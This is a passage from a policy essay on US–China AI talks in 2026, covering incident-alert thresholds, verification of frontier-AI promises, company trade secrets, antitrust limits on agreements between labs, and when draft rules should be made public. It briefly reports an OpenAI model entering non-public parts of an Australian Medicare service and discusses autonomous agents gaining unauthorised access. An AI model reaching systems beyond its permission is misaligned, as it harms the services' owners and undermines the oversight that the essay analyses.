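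Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, the most specific result of the talks. No written statement released afterward included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's wording also varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and also that no "major military operation" should begin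 without a human. The first version would prevent software from choosing a supply route by itself, while the second might allow it to fire at a single drone. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The dialogue led by He and Bessent was a separate meeting, dated 27 November in UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. By 5 December there was no confirmation that it had taken place and no public report of what it had settled. The November diplomacy therefore produced a general sentence from China and an unwritten military understanding described by one American official, but no published alert threshold.

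### What should trigger an alert

Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consultancy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

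In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that individual records were accessed. If the same thing happened to a Chinese government service, Triolo's trigger would require an alert and Chan's probably would not. A low threshold catches problems early but may produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. With a high threshold, the first alert may come only after serious harm, such as a hospital closure.

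Christopher LaRoche warned in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Soviet Union and the United States addressed a similar danger in a public agreement in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement set no numerical threshold, but incidents were easier to define because a possible nuclear explosion is much rarer and more recognisable than an AI agent entering the wrong database.

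Publishing an AI alert threshold would add little risk, since both governments would already know it. The alerts themselves would be more sensitive because they might reveal an unpatched flaw in a power grid or how one country had detected the other's agent. The governments could publish the types of incident they would report and keep the individual reports secret, as the parties to START I did with many of their notices.

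### A joint proposal for verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the two governments might check each other's promises. It begins with past cooperation and then discusses how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

An inspector could more easily check the claim that a particular data centre ran no training job above 10^25 FLOP between January and March than a goal such as "neither country will train a dangerous model in secret". The claim specifies a place, a limit and a period, so the two sides can work out what evidence would prove it false. They could also publish the claim while keeping the data centre's records confidential.

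The paper groups the ways of checking such claims into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Evaluators working inside a company, re-running part of a training job, and monitors attached to chips or cables seem to be natural examples. The paper describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and does not present any approach as ready for a treaty. It calls for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

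They also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. Each country would suspect that a device designed in the other contained a hidden way to send information home. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 reduced a similar suspicion by letting American and Soviet teams measure each other's nuclear tests. For AI, researchers could start with less sensitive work, such as attaching a monitoring device to a small group of chips, training a model whose design is already public, and inviting engineers from both countries to try to fool the device. Neither side would have to expose its best model, and both could publish the device's design and the results.

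This would fit Chan's suggestion, reported by EconoTimes, that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. Chan also warned that distrust could hold cooperation back. The joint paper is evidence that experts in both countries can write and publish a common text, but they do not speak for their governments. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers then supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

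### Companies hold the secrets

Most of the information needed to verify an AI agreement belongs to companies, whereas the US government owned the missiles that Russian inspectors would visit under New START. A government might offer its rival access to training records without knowing what they contain or what else the rival could learn from them.

Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Australian case, the government did not learn about the June breach until September, according to Information Age, so a hotline between two capitals would have been useless during those three months.

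The chemical weapons talks, with their published drafts and trial inspections, are a better precedent for AI than the missile treaties because they also involved companies' trade secrets. AI companies may have more to lose, since stolen model weights could give a competitor most of what a developer has spent years building, while a chemical plant's secrets may cover only one process among many. Negotiators may therefore need to discuss an inspection clause with companies in confidence, even if they plan to publish the clause.

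Confidential consultation also gives the companies an advantage over everyone else, as the campaigners in Brussels complained. A government can reduce that advantage by publishing the proposed clause and each company's general objection, while keeping the technical evidence secret.

### Rivals may not agree on everything in private

Unlike governments, which can agree in secret to build fewer missiles, two companies that privately agree to delay their next AI models may be breaking competition law, because they are agreeing to restrict what they sell.

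A safety motive might not protect the companies under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on when to release them, but the companies could not be certain which agreements a court would allow.

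Most of the legal ways to reduce this risk involve some publicity. Companies can ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, and the department normally publishes its answer. The Defense Production Act can protect certain government-sponsored agreements for national defence, but requires official supervision and a full transcript of the meetings where they are developed. The European Commission's guidelines treat a common standard more favourably if any company can take part and the procedure is transparent.

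AI companies therefore have a reason to negotiate in public that Kissinger and Dobrynin did not have. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued about perplexity limits in published posts, which probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on a limit in private. The White House accord raises the same concern because it leaves standards to meetings between rivals. Those meetings do not have to be broadcast, but it will be harder to accuse the companies of using safety as cover for a cartel if officials attend and the companies publish their decisions.

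### Rules that age during the talks

New START's counting rules lasted for 15 years. Negotiators worked on the joint draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than eight years, and most of the poisons that concerned them were the same at the end as at the start.

Measures used in AI rules can go out of date before drafting finishes. The EU code took just over nine months from its first meeting to its final text. At the rate of progress in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by 56 per cent in nine months, so a compute threshold chosen on the first day of drafting would be more than twice as high as intended by the last day.

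People who want quick, private talks can cite this against long public consultations. But secret drafting also takes time, and it may keep experts from pointing out that a test is obsolete until after the parties have signed. The EU's published drafts at least let experts raise such problems every few months.

Rapid change also makes the first version of a rule less important than its revisions. An agreement might publish its original text but leave all later changes to a committee that meets in private. The published numbers could then be irrelevant within two years. Publishing each change once the committee adopts it, as New START's commission did, would partly solve this.

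A company may have good reason to withhold the details of a test while it is in use, but much less reason once newer models have made the test useless. The parties could set a release date in advance, as START I did for inspection notices. They would still need an exception for test questions about weapons, which can remain dangerous after the test is obsolete.

### Early secrecy or early publicity

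The case for early secrecy is strongest in the US–China talks, because leaders have taken public positions that make compromise difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. In Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". If the press reported an early American idea about compute limits, critics in Washington could call it global governance and officials in Beijing could call it the trap that Sullivan described. In private, the two delegations could at least find out whether any limit interested both of them.

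Triolo argued that the incident channel would last only if the two sides protected sensitive information, but neither he nor Chan argued that the alert threshold itself should remain secret. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two sides would allow. If so, negotiators should be careful with publicity, but they also have few concessions to protect through secrecy.

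Supporters of early publicity can point to the EU code, where legislators objected to a change while the drafters could still respond. The campaigners in Brussels wanted more early publicity and less private access for developers. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri's proposal does not depend on open talks, but the duties would fall on companies, and two governments negotiating in private could easily agree on a test that no laboratory knew how to run.

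How early a rule needs to be public depends partly on who has to carry it out. The two militaries could follow a private rule about human control of weapons, although outsiders could not tell whether they did. An incident threshold, however, depends on engineers, hospital managers and company lawyers recognising an event and reporting it within hours. They need to see the definition before the channel opens, preferably while someone can still correct it.
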